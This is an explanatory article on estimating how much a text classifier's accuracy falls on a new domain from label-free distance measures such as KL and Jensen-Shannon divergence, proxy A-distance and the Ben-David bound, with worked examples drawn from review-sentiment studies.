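# Predicting accuracy loss on new text domains from token, TF-IDF and embedding distances

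## What is covariate drift, and what would it mean to predict accuracy from it?

Covariate drift, often called covariate shift, is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning model receives and those it learned from, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In language processing, the inputs are texts, and drift usually occurs when a model is applied to texts on other subjects or in another style. Models often lose accuracy on these new texts. Measuring the loss requires people to label a sample of them with correct answers, which takes time and money. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the loss from the distance between the new texts and the old ones, which requires no labels.

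A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether a review is favourable or unfavourable. In *Domain Divergences*, Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) trained one on book reviews, starting from a small pretrained language model named DistilBERT. Its F-score, which combines two kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.92 on book reviews it had not seen and 0.87 on camera reviews. They could calculate that five-point loss because their camera reviews had labels. A shop that uses the same classifier on its own camera reviews has no labels, but it can compare the text of the two sets and see that "lens" and "battery" are common in the camera reviews and "chapter" in the book reviews. Drift metrics are meant to let the shop predict the 0.87 from such differences, or at least predict that the score will be a few points worse.

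### Domains, and three ways they can differ

A domain is a body of text with its own topics and style. The source domain is the one a model learned from, and the target domain is the one where someone wants to use it. In practice, experimenters use whatever divisions their data offers. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) treated each of 43 Amazon product categories as a domain, and separately treated each year of Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015 as a domain. Their models lost 1.04 points of accuracy on average when moved between categories, and only 0.20 when moved to a later year.

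The usual assumption that one dataset is one domain is less secure than it looks. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues checked it with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when items are closer to their own group than to the next one. Most of the scores were slightly below zero. This is plausible, because a camera review that complains about late delivery could have come from any category. A distance between two datasets averages over texts like that.

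To say how two domains differ, write x for a text and y for its label. The joint distribution of texts and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the kinds of shift by which of the four right-hand pieces change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, camera reviews mention shutters and book reviews mention plots, but "I want my money back" is a complaint in both.

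In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. For example, complaints might rise from a fifth of all reviews to three-fifths after a bad production batch, while the complaints themselves read much as they did before.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same text can have a different correct label. For example, a shop might decide to count three-star reviews as positive when the training data counted them as negative. Labelling rules vary like this between projects. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, labelled three-star reviews as negative, while Chang and colleagues excluded them.

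Some definitions of concept shift also require P(x) to stay fixed. Real moves can mix all three.

Covariate shift can reduce accuracy even though the correct label for each input hasn't changed, because a trained model only approximates P(y|x), and it does so best for the kinds of text that were plentiful in training. A classifier trained on books, for example, may have had no examples of the word "grainy", so its predictions for text containing that word may be unreliable. *Shift Happens* (2021) shows formally that covariate shift can make a classifier underperform unless it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it always picks the most probable label for the input, which no real text classifier is guaranteed to do.

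Label shift works differently. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of favourable reviews right and 85% of complaints. If complaints rise from a fifth of all reviews to three-fifths, its accuracy falls from 93% to 89%, although it is as good at each kind of review as before. The word counts change too, since more complaints mean more uses of "refund" and "broken", so a drift metric would rise as accuracy fell. But if the classifier got 85% of favourable reviews right and 95% of complaints, the same change in the text would raise its accuracy from 87% to 91%. The shop can't tell from the text alone which case it is in.

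Under pure concept shift the text doesn't change at all. Any distance between old and new text stays near zero while accuracy falls.

Predicting accuracy from text distance depends heavily on the shift being mostly covariate. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues assume that it is, because checking would require target labels that nobody has. Chang and colleagues removed label shift by sampling equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews in every Amazon domain. This is a sensible way to isolate one effect, but it makes their test easier than a shop's inbox, where the share of complaints varies.

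### What a drift metric compares

A drift metric is any number that says how far target text lies from source text without using target labels. Three families matter most here. The oldest and simplest compares word frequencies: count how often each word (or token, the word-piece that a language model reads) occurs in each body of text, then measure how far apart the two lists of relative frequencies are. TF-IDF vectors refine the counting. They multiply a word's count in a document by a factor that is larger the fewer documents contain the word, so that "the" weighs almost nothing and "aperture" a good deal. The third family uses embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to texts. Here the attraction is meaning. Chang and colleagues offer the pair "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic", which are far apart by word choice and close in sense, and a good embedding should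 place them near each other. (A further approach, the proxy A-distance, trains a second classifier to tell source text from target text and reads the distance off its success.)

Metrics also differ in whether they depend on the model. A model-agnostic metric uses nothing from inside the model whose accuracy is being predicted. For example, anyone with the two sets of texts can compute a distance between their word frequencies, even if the model is only available through another company's interface. But this distance is the same for every model, so it can't show that one classifier will lose two points of accuracy on camera reviews and another will lose ten. A model-dependent metric uses the model's internals, such as the embeddings a classifier produces after training on book reviews.

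A drift metric can give one score to the whole set of camera reviews (dataset-level) or score each review by its distance from the training set (example-level). Example-level scores suit a live system, where texts arrive one at a time and someone wants to flag the doubtful ones. They are also noisier when distance is based on word counts, because a single review contains only a small fraction of the words in the language.

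### The standard test

In most experiments on dataset-level metrics, the experimenter gathers labelled text from several domains, trains one model on each, and tests every model on its own domain and all the others. The accuracy drop for a pair of domains is accuracy on the source test data minus accuracy on the target data. It can be negative. For example, the movie-review classifier of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues did slightly better on books (0.84) than on movies (0.83). With n domains there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the 23 review domains of Elsahar and Gallé gave 506. For each pair, the experimenter computes the drift metric from the texts and uses the target labels only to find the true drop.

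The result is a scatter plot with drift on one axis and accuracy drop on the other. The 506 points tend to look like more evidence than they are, because they come from just 23 source domains and are far from independent.

One way to judge the scatter is to correlate distance with accuracy drop. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points come to a straight line. Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with drops of 2, 4 and 6 points give a Pearson correlation of 1. Spearman's coefficient depends only on the order. If the drops were 1, 2 and 12 points, Spearman's would still be 1, because the larger distance always goes with the larger drop, but Pearson's would fall to 0.90. Some papers don't make clear which they used. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues report "correlation" without naming the coefficient. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across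 Domains without Labeled Data?*, name Spearman's but print Pearson's formula, applied to raw accuracies.

The other way is to fit a regression line and use it to predict the drop. Elsahar and Gallé took a model trained on one domain, held out the target domain, and fitted a straight line from metric to drop on the remaining labelled domains. They then computed the metric for the target, used the line to predict the drop, and compared the prediction with the true drop. Their baseline ignored the metric and always predicted the average drop over the other domains. For sentiment, this baseline was off by 5.2 points on average, so a metric is useful for prediction only if its average error is smaller than that.

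This procedure requires labelled test sets in several domains besides the source, so a team with labels only for book reviews can't use it. Chang and colleagues avoid this requirement by using drift scores for individual texts. They take labelled test data from the source domain only, record which texts the model got right, and fit a logistic regression that converts a text's drift score into the probability that the model is right. They then apply the regression to the target texts and average the probabilities to forecast accuracy. For the forecast to work, the regression has to hold for texts with higher drift scores than any it was fitted on.

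Forecasts can also be scored by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight than a plain average does. Forecasts that miss by 1 point in one domain and 7 in another have an average miss of 4 but an RMSE of 5, because the squared misses, 1 and 49, average to 25. Chang and colleagues report RMSE as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy won't change. A score of 50% means the forecasts have half that error, and a score over 100% means that assuming no change would have been more accurate.

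ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well single inputs are ranked. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen input the model got right has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. For example, if the model got four reviews right and one wrong, and the wrong one scores below three of the four, the AUC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

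### Why a good correlation is not yet a forecast

A correlation between distance and accuracy drop doesn't tell us how large the drop will be. Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with drops of 2, 4 and 6 points, but also with drops of 10, 20 and 30. Predicting a four-point drop from a distance of 0.2 requires the slope and intercept of the line, which come from labelled data.

They also have to come from the right labelled data. When Elsahar and Gallé plotted drift against accuracy drop, each metric showed an overall trend, but the trend differed between source domains, so they scored the forecasts instead of using overall correlations. For example, in the figures in Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, the book classifier loses 13 points on movie reviews, while the movie classifier gains about one point on books. A symmetric distance such as Jensen-Shannon divergence, a common way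 to compare word frequencies, has the same value in both directions, so a single line fitted over all pairs must forecast the same change for both.

The size of a correlation also depends on the choice of domains. Rammouz and colleagues tried to rank domains by estimated accuracy, mostly with models that predict another model's errors. They had more success on tweets from 15 American cities, where true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, than on 15 Amazon categories, where it was 1.5. When accuracies are that close, a small error in an estimate can change the ranking. When they artificially widened the gaps by adding errors to the classifier's output, the rank correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 without any improvement to the predictor. I therefore think a high correlation across very different domains is weak evidence that a method can rank two product categories in the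 same shop.

Ranking individual inputs well doesn't guarantee a good accuracy forecast either. Chang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 87.9% on telephone text and 84.1% on fiction. Distances between the trained model's own embeddings ranked the fiction examples fairly well, with an AUC of 0.702, while a set of model-agnostic metrics did barely better than chance, at 0.532. But the accuracy forecast from the embedding distances was off by 7.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the model-agnostic set and 3.8 for assuming no change at all. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Subtracting ten percentage points from every predicted probability leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the accuracy forecast by ten points.

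## Does a larger distance between datasets have to mean a larger loss?

A larger distance between datasets allows a larger loss but doesn't guarantee one. Under covariate shift, a short calculation shows what else the loss depends on.

### Which texts become more common

Write e(x) for a model's error rate on text x, meaning the chance that its answer for x is wrong. Covariate shift leaves the relation between texts and labels alone, so e(x) is the same in both domains. The model's overall error in a domain is the average of e(x), weighted by how often each text occurs there. Subtracting the source average from the target average gives

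target error − source error = Σ e(x) × (P_target(x) − P_source(x))

where the sum runs over all texts.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gets 5% of plain reviews wrong and 25% of sarcastic ones. If book reviews are 80% plain and 20% sarcastic, its error rate on book reviews is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. If camera reviews are half plain and half sarcastic, its error rate on them is 15%, which is 6 points higher.

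The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts. In this example it is 30 points, because sarcastic reviews went from 20% to 50%. The rise in error cannot exceed this distance, because e(x) lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the model is wrong on every text that became more common and right on every text that became rarer. Its error would then rise by 30 points, five times the actual rise.

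The same identity can be rearranged as

rise in error = total variation distance × (error on texts that became more common − error on texts that became rarer)

where each error is an average weighted by how much the probabilities changed. For the camera reviews, this is 0.30 × (25% − 5%) = 6 points. A distance computed from the texts estimates only the first factor. The second depends on the model, and it can be negative. If camera reviews were 95% plain, the distance would be 15 points and the error would fall from 9% to 6%. If they were all plain, the distance would be 20 points and the error would fall to 5%, so the larger distance would go with the larger improvement.

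When the correct labels change as well, the change in loss has a second part. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the change in average loss as a covariate-shift term, which is the identity above for any loss function, plus an outcome-shift term. The outcome-shift term is the average, over target texts, of how much the model's expected loss changes when the target's labels replace the source's. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a similar split, but isolates the effect of changed labels by comparing the model's expected loss under source and target labels on one shared distribution of inputs. Both methods need target labels, so they can explain a measured drop but cannot forecast one from text alone.

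Gains on some parts of the data can also offset losses on others, so that overall accuracy changes little. Singh and colleagues give the example of a hospital-readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference might hide a much larger drop for some group of patients.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theoretical link between distance and loss comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They start with a bound based on variation distance, with an extra term for any difference between the labelling rules of the two domains. (Their distance is twice the one above; Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version without the doubling.)

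They then point out two problems with total variation distance. First, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of a thousand book reviews will probably have no review in common, so a direct comparison would put them at the maximum distance even though they come from the same domain. Second, it is defined over every possible set of texts, including sets irrelevant to the mistakes a classifier could make.

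Their solution is to fix a class of classifiers, H, such as all linear classifiers over word counts. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of book reviews and some share of camera reviews. The HΔH-divergence ("H delta H") is twice the largest gap between those two shares that any pair in H can produce. For every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × HΔH-divergence + λ

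When the divergence is estimated from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve, and h* denotes that classifier.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Wherever h is wrong on a target text, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target text.
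2. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement on target text is at most their disagreement on source text plus half the divergence.
3. On source text, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

For example, suppose h gets 8% of book reviews wrong, half the divergence is 20 points, and h* gets 6% of book reviews and 7% of camera reviews wrong. The bound on the camera error is then 8 + 20 + (6 + 7) = 41%. The same argument works with the domains swapped, so the two errors can differ by at most 33 points, and the camera error could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. If half the divergence were 10 points, the range would be 0% to 31%. A larger distance widens the range of possible errors, but the bound can't be used to predict where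 in that range the error will fall.

Computing λ also requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. They treat λ as negligible for product reviews, because a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for any product. That seems reasonable for words like "excellent" and "awful", but less so for tasks where each project has its own labelling rules.

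They illustrated the theory with linear classifiers on Amazon reviews, using apparel as the target domain and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as sources. More distant sources gave higher error on apparel, but for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error expected from random guessing on a two-class task. They say their plotted bounds are not numerical proxies for the true error.

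This looseness is common. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) describes such bounds as usually vacuous in practice, meaning that they rule out nothing. The bounds are always vacuous when a classifier in the class can perfectly separate the two domains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that, for learned representations, the bound is loose if a classifier can easily tell source from target.

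Part of the problem is that the HΔH-divergence takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, although the user cares about one model. Rosenfeld and Garg keep that model fixed and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on source text and disagree with it on target text. If the model gets 8% of source texts wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source texts and 25% of target texts, their bound on target error is 8 + 25 − 2 = 31%, plus a term for sample size. The bound assumes that the model's error rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. In their experiments the bound held almost every time and stayed informative, but they tested it only on image datasets, so the result may not carry over to text.

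### Large distance without loss, and loss without distance

Suppose every camera review arrives with the line "Sent from the camera department" at the top, and no book review has it. The total variation distance is now 1, the largest possible, because no text can occur in both domains. A linear classifier over word counts can detect the line, so the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum too. But a sentiment classifier that gives those words no weight makes exactly the same predictions with the line as without it. If the reviews are otherwise alike, accuracy doesn't change. (A neural network might react to the unfamiliar line, so the loss is zero only if the model really ignores it.)

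Accuracy can also fall when the distance is zero, if the labels change meaning. Suppose the shop starts counting three-star reviews as favourable instead of unfavourable, and a fifth of all reviews have three stars. A classifier that was right about 90% of every kind of review under the old rule is now right about only 10% of the three-star reviews. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, while every distance between the texts stays at zero. In the Ben-David bound, the change appears only in λ. Any single classifier must be wrong about each three-star review under one of the two rules, so λ is at least 20 points.

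*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a small distance can come with a large loss even under covariate shift, which rules out changed labels. In one of its examples, inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The classifiers in H are thresholds, which give one label below a cut-off and the other above it. No threshold can do much to separate the source points from the target points interleaved with them, so the distance is close to zero. Yet the best classifier for the source gets nearly every target point wrong. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains, so none has conflicting labels.

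The same is largely true of long texts. Few camera reviews appear word for word among the book reviews, so almost any labelling of the camera reviews is technically consistent with covariate shift.

Two more examples from the same paper show that the same distance can accompany opposite results. In both, the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target is the top tenth, from 0.9 to 1. The best threshold classifier for the source assigns label 0 to everything above 0.7, which gives 10% error on the source. It gets every target point wrong if the target's labels are all 1, and every point right if they are all 0. The source and target inputs are the same in both cases, so any distance computed between them is also the same.

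The main reply to such examples is that labels that alternate from one point to the next are an odd model of language. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already conceded in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) that someone could construct cases like these, but they didn't expect them in realistic problems, where the labelling rule is about equally simple in both domains. This assumption about the task is plausible for sentiment, but unlabelled text can't confirm it.

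*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for accuracy estimates in general. The same labelled source data and unlabelled target data can be consistent with one target error under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so no method can estimate the error correctly in both cases. One recent response, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as testable learning with distribution shift, requires the learner to either produce a predictor with low error or reject the target sample.

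### Proxy A-distance

Computing the HΔH-divergence exactly is impractical, so researchers usually compute the proxy A-distance (PAD) instead. PAD approximates the simpler H-divergence, which is defined using the examples that one classifier labels positive rather than those on which two classifiers disagree.

Mix equal numbers of source and target texts, and train a domain classifier to tell which is which. Let a be the share of source texts that it calls "source", and b the share of target texts that it calls "source". The H-divergence is twice the largest gap a − b that any classifier in H can achieve. The domain classifier makes a mistake on a share 1 − a of the source texts and a share b of the target texts, so its error rate is

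ε = ½ × (1 − a + b)

Rearranging gives a − b = 1 − 2ε, and therefore

PAD = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

PAD is 2 if the domain classifier makes no mistakes, 1 if it gets 500 of 2,000 texts wrong (ε = 0.25), and 0 if it does no better than random guessing (ε = 0.5). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains the classifier on one part of the mixed texts and measures ε on the rest, so the classifier can't score well just by memorising the texts.

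PAD takes little compute and needs no task labels, but substituting it for the divergence in the bound breaks the guarantee. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so people train one that makes somewhat more, which makes PAD too small. In the setting of the 2010 bound, the H-divergence that PAD approximates is also no larger than the HΔH-divergence. Both errors can lower the computed bound, so the true target error can exceed it.

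PAD also depends on the domain classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the divergence depends explicitly on the class of classifiers used to separate the domains. A network that uses word order may detect differences that a word-counting classifier misses. PAD values from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used similar domain classifiers.

Ben-David and colleagues (2006) reported an early example of a low PAD with poor results. They trained a part-of-speech tagger (which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on) on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, PAD was 1.796, meaning the domain classifier was wrong about 5% of the time, and the tagger's error was 25.3%. Compressing the features to 200 random combinations lowered PAD to 0.223 but raised the tagger's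 error to 56.1%. A third representation, designed to keep features that behave alike in both domains, had a PAD of 0.211 and an error of 21.6%.

The random compression made the domains hard to tell apart by destroying information, including information the tagger needed. It also fitted the source data badly. So the result is evidence that a low PAD doesn't guarantee low target error, but it doesn't show a large drop from source to target.

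### Elsahar and Gallé's test on 562 domain pairs

Whether distance predicts loss in real text therefore has to be tested. Elsahar and Gallé did this in 2019 on two tasks. For sentiment, they used 21 Amazon product categories plus Yelp and IMDB reviews, with 10,000 training and 1,000 test reviews per domain, which gave 506 ordered pairs of domains. For part-of-speech tagging, they made eight domains of about 4,000 sentences each from four English treebanks (collections of sentences with grammatical labels), which gave 56 ordered pairs. Their models were bidirectional LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was standard before fine-tuned transformers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer models.

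They compared three families of metric:

- **Domain classifiers.** This family contains PAD and a variant called PAD*. They leave out the factor of 2, so their values run from 0 to 1.
- **Confidence.** CONF is the fall in the model's average confidence between source and target text. CONF_CALIB is the same after rescaling the confidences to match accuracy better on source validation data.
- **Reverse classification accuracy.** For RCA, the model labels the target texts, a second model trains on those labels, and the metric is how much worse the second model does on held-out source text. RCA* tries to remove the loss that comes from the round trip itself, by comparing the second model with one that went through the same process using source text only.

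PAD* addresses the problem with headers. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of finding names in newsgroup posts, where the "To:" line reveals which group a post came from but is arguably irrelevant to the task. Ordinary PAD is computed from the raw text, so the "To:" line adds to the distance. For PAD*, they first train the task model on source data and freeze it, then give the domain classifier only the output of the model's last hidden layer. If the model has learned to discard a feature, that feature shouldn't affect PAD*. Unlike PAD, PAD* therefore depends on the task model.

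The table gives the average error of the regression forecasts in percentage points, with the largest error in parentheses. The last column is for a modified sentiment test described below.

| Metric | Sentiment | Tagging | Sentiment with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 5.20 (12.77) | 1.06 (1.67) | 4.35 (10.79) |
| PAD | 2.51 (8.16) | 1.24 (1.70) | 4.35 (10.79) |
| PAD* | 2.15 (4.64) | 0.89 (0.99) | 4.60 (10.77) |
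| CONF | 2.85 (8.86) | 0.89 (1.75) | 2.88 (5.50) |
| CONF_CALIB | 2.67 (8.13) | 1.12 (1.83) | 2.81 (5.48) |
| RCA | 2.88 (7.17) | 1.08 (1.58) | 3.63 (9.56) |
| RCA* | 2.92 (7.42) | 1.05 (1.42) | 3.67 (8.44) |
| All six together | 2.22 (5.02) | 1.03 (1.78) | 3.02 (5.88) |

On sentiment, every metric roughly halved the baseline's error. PAD* had the lowest average error, and its advantage was clearest in the worst case, where its prediction was off by 4.6 points and PAD's by 8.2. Combining all six metrics didn't improve on PAD* alone, perhaps because each line was fitted to so few data points.

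The tagging results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their metrics improve significantly on the baseline, but in their table PAD, CONF_CALIB and RCA did worse. The baseline, which always guesses the average drop, was off by only about one point, so there was little room for improvement. PAD* still did best. Its average error matched CONF's, and its largest error was much smaller.

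The sentiment results also show the difference between a bound and a forecast. In Elsahar and Gallé's plot, PAD runs from about 0.65 to 1. On their scale PAD estimates half the divergence, so the Ben-David bound would let error rise by 65 points or more for every pair, which rules out nothing in a two-class task. Yet a line fitted to the same PAD values was off by only 2.5 points on average. The useful information came from the labelled domains used to fit the line. In the earlier example with plain and sarcastic reviews, the slope was the difference between the model's error rates on the two types. Their blog post about the work, *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*, describes the regression as learning how fragile a particular model is to shifts of different sizes. Elsahar and Gallé also found that three labelled domains were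 enough for acceptable forecasts, though more domains reduced the error.

They then tested the header problem directly by repeating the sentiment experiment with one tag at the start of every source review and a different tag at the start of every target review. The tags were unrelated to sentiment but made the two domains trivial to tell apart, so PAD rose to 1 for every pair. When a metric has the same value for every pair, the regression can only predict the average drop, which is why PAD's errors in the last column are identical to the baseline's. The confidence metrics had about the same errors as they did without the tags.

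PAD*, which was meant to handle this, did slightly worse than the baseline. The depth of the task model seems to explain why. With two layers, PAD* stayed close to 1 for every pair, evidently because the layer used by the domain classifier still contained the tag. With five layers, the values spread out again and the forecasts improved, which suggests that the upper layers of the deeper models had learned to discard the tag.

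Tags this obvious are rare in practice, and anyone who notices a header can delete it before computing PAD. Email signatures, website boilerplate and product names are harder to remove completely, and a domain classifier can use any of them to tell the datasets apart. PAD still became a standard metric, and Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues later included it in their comparison of 12 divergence measures.

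## How are distances between word counts and TF-IDF vectors computed?

A distance between word counts can be computed by counting words and applying a formula, without training a classifier as PAD requires, and anyone can look up which words produced it. But experimenters make several choices before applying the formula, and some of these can double or halve the result.

### From text to word frequencies

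A tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for counting, might turn the camera review "The battery was good. The cover was not." into eight lower-case words. Some tokenizers also split rarer words into pieces, so "grainy" might become "grain" and "y". Fewer units then occur in only one of the two domains, but "grain" also matches a book review about farming. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues counted words, whereas Chang and colleagues counted the pieces that RoBERTa reads.

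Many experimenters then remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "was". Stop-word lists often include "not", so this review would be reduced to "battery", "good" and "cover", losing the complaint about the cover. Removing stop words also tends to raise the measured distance. For example, if they make up half of the text in both domains, with the same frequencies in each, removing them exactly doubles the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence.

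The two datasets also need a shared vocabulary, so that each word has a frequency in both. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues removed stop words and kept the 10,000 most frequent words across all their domains, as Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017) had done in *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis*. The cut-off reduces computation and drops words too rare to count reliably, but some of those words are specialist terms that distinguish a domain. Because the vocabulary depends on every domain in the study, adding a domain can change the distance between two existing ones.

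Dividing each word's count by the total gives the relative frequencies. To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose that the shared vocabulary has only four words, and that each dataset contains 1,000 of them:

| Word | Book reviews (P) | Camera reviews (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| story | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| cover | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| battery | 0.1 | 0.4 |

### Divergences between two sets of frequencies

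The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a word's two frequencies, weighted by how often the word occurs in the first dataset:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log₂(P(w) / Q(w))

For the table, "good" contributes nothing, "story" contributes 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.475, "cover" contributes 0.2, and "battery" contributes −0.2, which makes 0.475 bits. Swapping the two datasets gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.542 bits, because the large ratio for "battery" now has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1. (Ruder and colleagues print the formula without its logarithm, presumably by mistake. In that form, two identical datasets would be at a distance of 1.)

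The two directions of KL divergence give different values, so a user has to pick one. Putting the target first gives a high value when the target often uses words that were rare in training, which seems most likely to cause errors. Nguyen, Mulvad and colleagues (2021) used this direction in *Zero-Shot Learning in Named-Entity Recognition with External Knowledge* for a system that finds names in text. They found that KL divergence accounted for 19% of the variation in the system's scores across pairs of domains.

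The JS divergence avoids the choice of direction. It compares each dataset with their midpoint M, whose frequencies are the averages of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

Here M = (0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.25). KL(P‖M) is 0.126 bits and KL(Q‖M) is 0.113 bits, so JS is 0.120 bits. JS is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 bit for datasets with no word in common. Each word's contribution is zero or positive, so a user can rank the words by contribution. "Battery" accounts for 58% of the total here, "story" for 32% and "cover" for 10%. If an email signature were at the top of such a list, the user would know to delete it.

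The number reported for the same divergence depends on the logarithm base and on whether the software takes a square root. With natural logarithms, 0.120 bits becomes 0.083, and the maximum is 0.693 instead of 1. Some software returns the square root, which has the formal properties of a distance and turns 0.120 into 0.346. Changing the logarithm base multiplies every value by the same constant, so it doesn't affect correlations. Taking the square root keeps the domain pairs in the same order, so it doesn't affect Spearman's coefficient, but it can change Pearson's.

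The Rényi divergence is a generalisation of KL with a parameter α, which must be positive and different from 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ P(w)^α × Q(w)^(1−α)

A higher α gives more influence to words that are much more frequent in P than in Q. For the four words, the divergence is 0.257 bits at α = 0.5 and 0.787 bits at α = 2. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used α = 0.99, following an earlier study of parsing. At that setting the divergence nearly equals KL (0.472 and 0.475 bits for the four words), and in their experiments the two measures' correlations with the performance drop never differed by more than 0.002.

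Unigram cross-entropy is the average loss of a very simple language model, which predicts each word from its overall frequency in the source and ignores the words around it:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

The cross-entropy of the camera reviews under the book frequencies is 2.26 bits per word. It is the sum of KL(Q‖P) (0.54) and the entropy of the camera reviews (1.72). Entropy measures how varied a text's words are and doesn't depend on the source. Cross-entropy is therefore above zero even when source and target are identical (1.85 bits for book reviews under their own frequencies). A target with a more varied vocabulary can also have a higher cross-entropy without being further from the source in KL.

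Term vocabulary overlap (TVO) ignores frequencies and gives the share of the target's vocabulary that also occurs in the source:

TVO = |V_source ∩ V_target| / |V_target|

TVO measures similarity, so higher values mean closer domains. All four words occur in both datasets here, so TVO is 1 even though "battery" is four times as frequent in one as in the other. TVO makes most sense for tasks where errors occur mainly on unseen words. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues cite an earlier claim that this is true of part-of-speech tagging, and their own results fit it. TVO also rises with the size of the source sample, since a larger sample covers more of the target's vocabulary.

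### Words that occur in only one dataset

Now suppose that "story" never occurs in the camera reviews, whose frequencies become (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.4). The table shows how each measure changes.

| Measure | "Story" in both | "Story" missing from camera reviews |
|---|---|---|
| KL, books to cameras | 0.475 | infinite |
| KL, cameras to books | 0.542 | 0.800 |
| JS | 0.120 | 0.220 |
| Rényi (α = 0.99), books to cameras | 0.472 | 51.2 |
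| Cross-entropy of cameras under book frequencies | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| TVO, cameras as target | 1 | 1 |

KL from books to cameras is infinite because it contains the term 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0). In the other direction, the missing word has a weight of zero and contributes nothing. Cross-entropy would also be infinite for book reviews under the camera frequencies. Rényi divergence with α below 1 remains finite as long as the datasets share some word, but a value of 51.2 bits is of little practical use.

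JS avoids this problem because the midpoint M contains every word that occurs in either dataset. "Story" has a frequency of 0.15 in M, so each ratio is finite. A word's frequency in either dataset is at most twice its frequency in M, so JS can't exceed 1 bit.

The usual remedy for KL is smoothing, or adding a small number to every count before dividing. The result depends heavily on the size of that number. Adding 1 to each of the camera counts gives KL(P‖Q) = 2.27 bits, while adding 0.01 gives 4.26 bits. JS changes much less, and adding 1 lowers it from 0.220 to 0.215.

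With 10,000 words and modest samples, many counts will be zero, so a KL value is hard to interpret or reproduce unless the smoothing rule is reported. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define their frequencies over one global vocabulary but do not say how they treated words missing from a domain. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, chose JS over KL for its symmetry and found that JS predicted translation quality better than training corpus size or language similarity did.

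### Two samples from the same domain

Two samples of book reviews will not have exactly the same word frequencies, even if the same customers wrote them in the same week. Because JS can't be negative, these chance differences always push it above zero instead of cancelling out as positive and negative errors do in an average.

For two samples of N words each, drawn independently from the same K-word vocabulary, the expected JS is roughly

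(K − 1) / (4 × N × ln 2) bits

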